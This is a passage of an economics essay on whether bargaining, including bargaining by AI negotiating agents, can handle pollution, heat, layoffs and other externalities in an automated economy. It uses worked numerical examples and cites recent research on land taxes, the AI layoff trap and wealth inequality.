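Tenants do worse because they have no land to sell. A family that pays $10,000 a year in rent has to leave when a company offers the landlord $1 million a year for the same plot. People who own no farmland would also pay more for food if growing wheat on an acre earned less than putting machines on it. Economists usually treat a rise in rent differently from smoke, because the landlord gains what the tenant loses. That may be a good reason to let rents rise, but the tenant still needs somewhere to live.

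Trammell and Patel point out that a land tax has a ceiling. If an acre can earn at most $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it if the tax is higher. The ceiling protects an owner who puts the land to its most profitable use, but not a couple who grow vegetables on land that could power a data centre, because they earn far less than the maximum.

This harm may be a long way off. Landowners and other owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share rising soon. They expect it to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A legislature could also cap or postpone property tax on people's homes, which would help the couple but not the tenant.

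### Two dollars each

The economist in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* starts with a noisy bakery, which can settle with a few neighbours by offering them money or free bread. A city government can regulate pollution that spreads across the city, but for global pollution, governments have to agree with each other first. And if the benefits come now and the harm comes later, politicians have little reason to act.

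Suppose that each year a project earns $10 billion and costs each of the world's eight billion people $2. The total harm is $16 billion, so the project does more damage than good. But nobody will go to court over $2. A thousand projects like this would cost each person $2,000 a year, which is more than many people have to live on, but no single project would be worth suing over.

With billions of people, bargaining would run into the same holdouts and free riding as with 10,000 neighbours, on a far larger scale.

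### AI agents as negotiators

AI might make such deals much cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that software agents could do most of the work behind transaction costs very cheaply. An agent can also spend months on one deal while it negotiates many others. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

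Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes what this might look like in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma raises the price for diesel trucks to use their street. A truck's agent then pays the family and their neighbours or picks another route. In another example, a factory wants to pollute more, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name the price at which they would accept it.

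Both examples assume that the residents have a right to clean air, since otherwise they would have nothing to sell. Suppose instead that 10,000 households without that right can each spare $40 for clean air, like the neighbours in the earlier budget example, and the factory earns $1 million by polluting. If organising themselves uses up half their money, they can offer $200,000. If agents organise them for free, they can offer the whole $400,000, but the factory would still refuse because it earns more by polluting.

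Krier accepts much of this. He calls the choice of who starts with the right a constitutional one, and writes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. To help poor people take part, he suggests that governments give out vouchers for agents, or a basic allowance of computing power that people can spend as they like. A voucher that pays only for a negotiator leaves the household with $40 to offer. A tradable allowance would increase the household's budget, as cash would, but somebody would have to fund it.

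Richer people might also have better agents. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published Krier's essay, warns that a world of contracts for everything could favour the rich. Krier thinks agents will become so cheap that this hardly matters, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but if more computing power makes an agent bargain better, people may spend more on it when more is at stake. They also stress that making a market more efficient does not determine who gets the gains.

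*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests bargaining between unequal agents. Pairs of AI agents play a board game in which each move uses up a chip of the right colour. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus five for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone, while the other needs at least one of the first player's chips. The stronger player loses five points by giving up a chip, and the weaker one can gain up to 75 from it, so there is plenty of room for a deal, but the agents did poorly on these boards.

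Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could improve the results beyond ordinary trading. In one version, the weaker player could promise some of its 20 finishing points in return for help. This solves the budget problem within the game, because cooperation produces the points that the player promises. But a quiet night doesn't give a household money that it could offer in return for the quiet. The six models in the experiment, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared in July 2026, so newer agents may bargain better.

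Agents look most useful to people who already own something that an AI company needs. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and copyright owners by April 2026. The deal with News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. An individual writer has little chance of negotiating a deal like that herself, but Jurcys and Fenwick think an agent could do it for her. They also expect agents to get into conflicts, collude and fail to coordinate. The writer's agent has something to sell only if the law requires AI companies to get permission to use her work, and courts are still deciding whether it does.

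Krier would let communities settle some questions by voting, with equal votes for rich and poor. This seems a better answer to poverty than vouchers, because voting costs a household nothing. But it doesn't help people who live outside the jurisdiction that decides, such as the Tennessee residents near xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

Another of his proposals might make refusing harder. To stop owners from naming absurd prices, he suggests taxing them on whatever price they claim. At a rate of 1% a year, someone who says her house is worth $10 million in order to block a building would pay $100,000 a year, whereas refusing costs nothing under an ordinary property rule.

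Krier does not think bargaining can handle everything. He writes that nobody can put a price on catastrophes such as a man-made pandemic, and that governments must prohibit what would cause them. Eight degrees of warming might belong in the same category, although no single company would cause it.

### When each company harms the rest

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that some bargains would fail even if negotiating cost nothing. In the layoffs they study, a company saves money by replacing a worker with AI, but the worker then spends less, and much of that lost spending would have gone to other companies.

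In their model, each layoff reduces the companies' total sales by

*ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w*

Here *w* is the worker's wage, *η* is the share of it that he replaces through a new job or benefits, and *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on these companies' products. With *N* companies of equal size, each one bears only *ℓ / N* of the loss.

Suppose ten companies employ one worker each, at $100 a day. AI would do the job for $60 a day, so a company saves $40 by switching. A laid-off worker replaces a quarter of his wage and would have spent 80% of the other $75 on the ten companies' products, so each layoff reduces their combined sales by $60 a day, or $6 per company.

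| What the other nine companies do | This company keeps its worker | This company switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their workers | $0 | Gains $34 |
| Switch to AI | Loses $54 | Loses $20 |

Switching leaves a company $34 better off whatever the others do, so all ten switch and each loses $20, although they would all have done better if they had all kept their workers.

Workers can't fix this by bargaining with their own employer. Severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and gives the worker something to spend, which reduces the problem. But most of the lost sales fall on the other nine companies, which are not part of the deal.

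The companies could try to make a deal. If seven of them agree to keep their workers and three don't, each of the seven loses $18 and each of the three gains $22, so every company would rather be one of the three. Any of the seven could also gain $34 by secretly breaking the deal, provided the others kept it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that an agreement among all the companies would not hold, because companies can't see how much their rivals have automated until it is too late to undo, and because cheating is harder to detect and punish when there are more companies. They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This seems too strong, because checking and enforcing a deal are transaction costs in Coase's sense, and AI agents might reduce them. A binding contract that took effect only if all ten companies signed could work, since the tenth company would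 then choose between losing nothing and losing $20. But any company could hold out for a payment from the rest, and a company that doesn't exist yet can't sign.

Their remedy is a tax like Pigou's, equal to the loss that each company causes the others:

*tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)*

In the example, this is $54 a job, so replacing the worker is no longer profitable. The result comes from a simple model in which the companies' owners spend nothing on the products, and nobody has tested it on real layoffs. But the reasoning about many companies does not depend on what the harm is.

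The companies have even less reason to limit waste heat. Each of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example bears only a tiny part of the damage its heat does to the group, and most of the harm falls on people outside the group. Even a perfect deal among all the companies would limit the heat only as far as it hurt their own profits, so the farmer would still need a way to make them take his loss into account.

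A tax on heat would do that without requiring him to pay anything, but companies can move to avoid it. Trammell and Patel expect robot factories to settle almost anywhere, including the open ocean and outer space, because they won't need local workers. The tax would work if it drove factories into space, but the farmer would be no cooler if they moved to a country without a heat tax.

### Would people be rich?

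The argument so far has assumed that the people harmed are too poor to pay for restraint. Trammell and Patel give a reason to doubt that this would hold in an AI economy. Today, extra machines are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them, which keeps wages up and limits what owners of capital can earn. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the machines' owners once AI and robots can do all the work. If people keep their titles to shares, as this section assumes, some of those harmed could become extremely rich and easily able to pay for clean air.

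Most people own very little of this capital, though. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. In 2022, 42% had no stocks. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value. The share of American corporate capital in private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

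Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think it could settle at about 0.95 after full automation, or keep rising if the rich save more and earn better returns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining cheap labour with imported machines.

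The people who could afford to pay companies to limit their harm would therefore often own those companies. A shareholder who earns $100 million a year from a company that heats the planet can pay for air conditioning and has little reason to pay the company to stop. A farmer without shares has strong reason to pay it to stop but doesn't have the money.

Even people who got much richer might fall behind the companies. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and the neighbours' wealth grows a hundredfold. The neighbours now have $4,000 instead of $40, and the factory gains $100,000 from polluting instead of $100. They can offer the factory 4% of what it would lose by stopping, down from 40%. They could afford better air filters, which might be enough against smoke but wouldn't protect a field from heat.

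Redistribution could change this. Trammell and Patel think it might be easier in one respect than it is today, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. They recommend a heavy, progressive tax on capital, which would probably have to be global to stop owners from moving their investments. Sharing the revenue might give an American household enough money to bargain with. A farmer in a poor country would benefit only if governments also shared it across borders, a hope that Trammell and Patel call "even more utopian".
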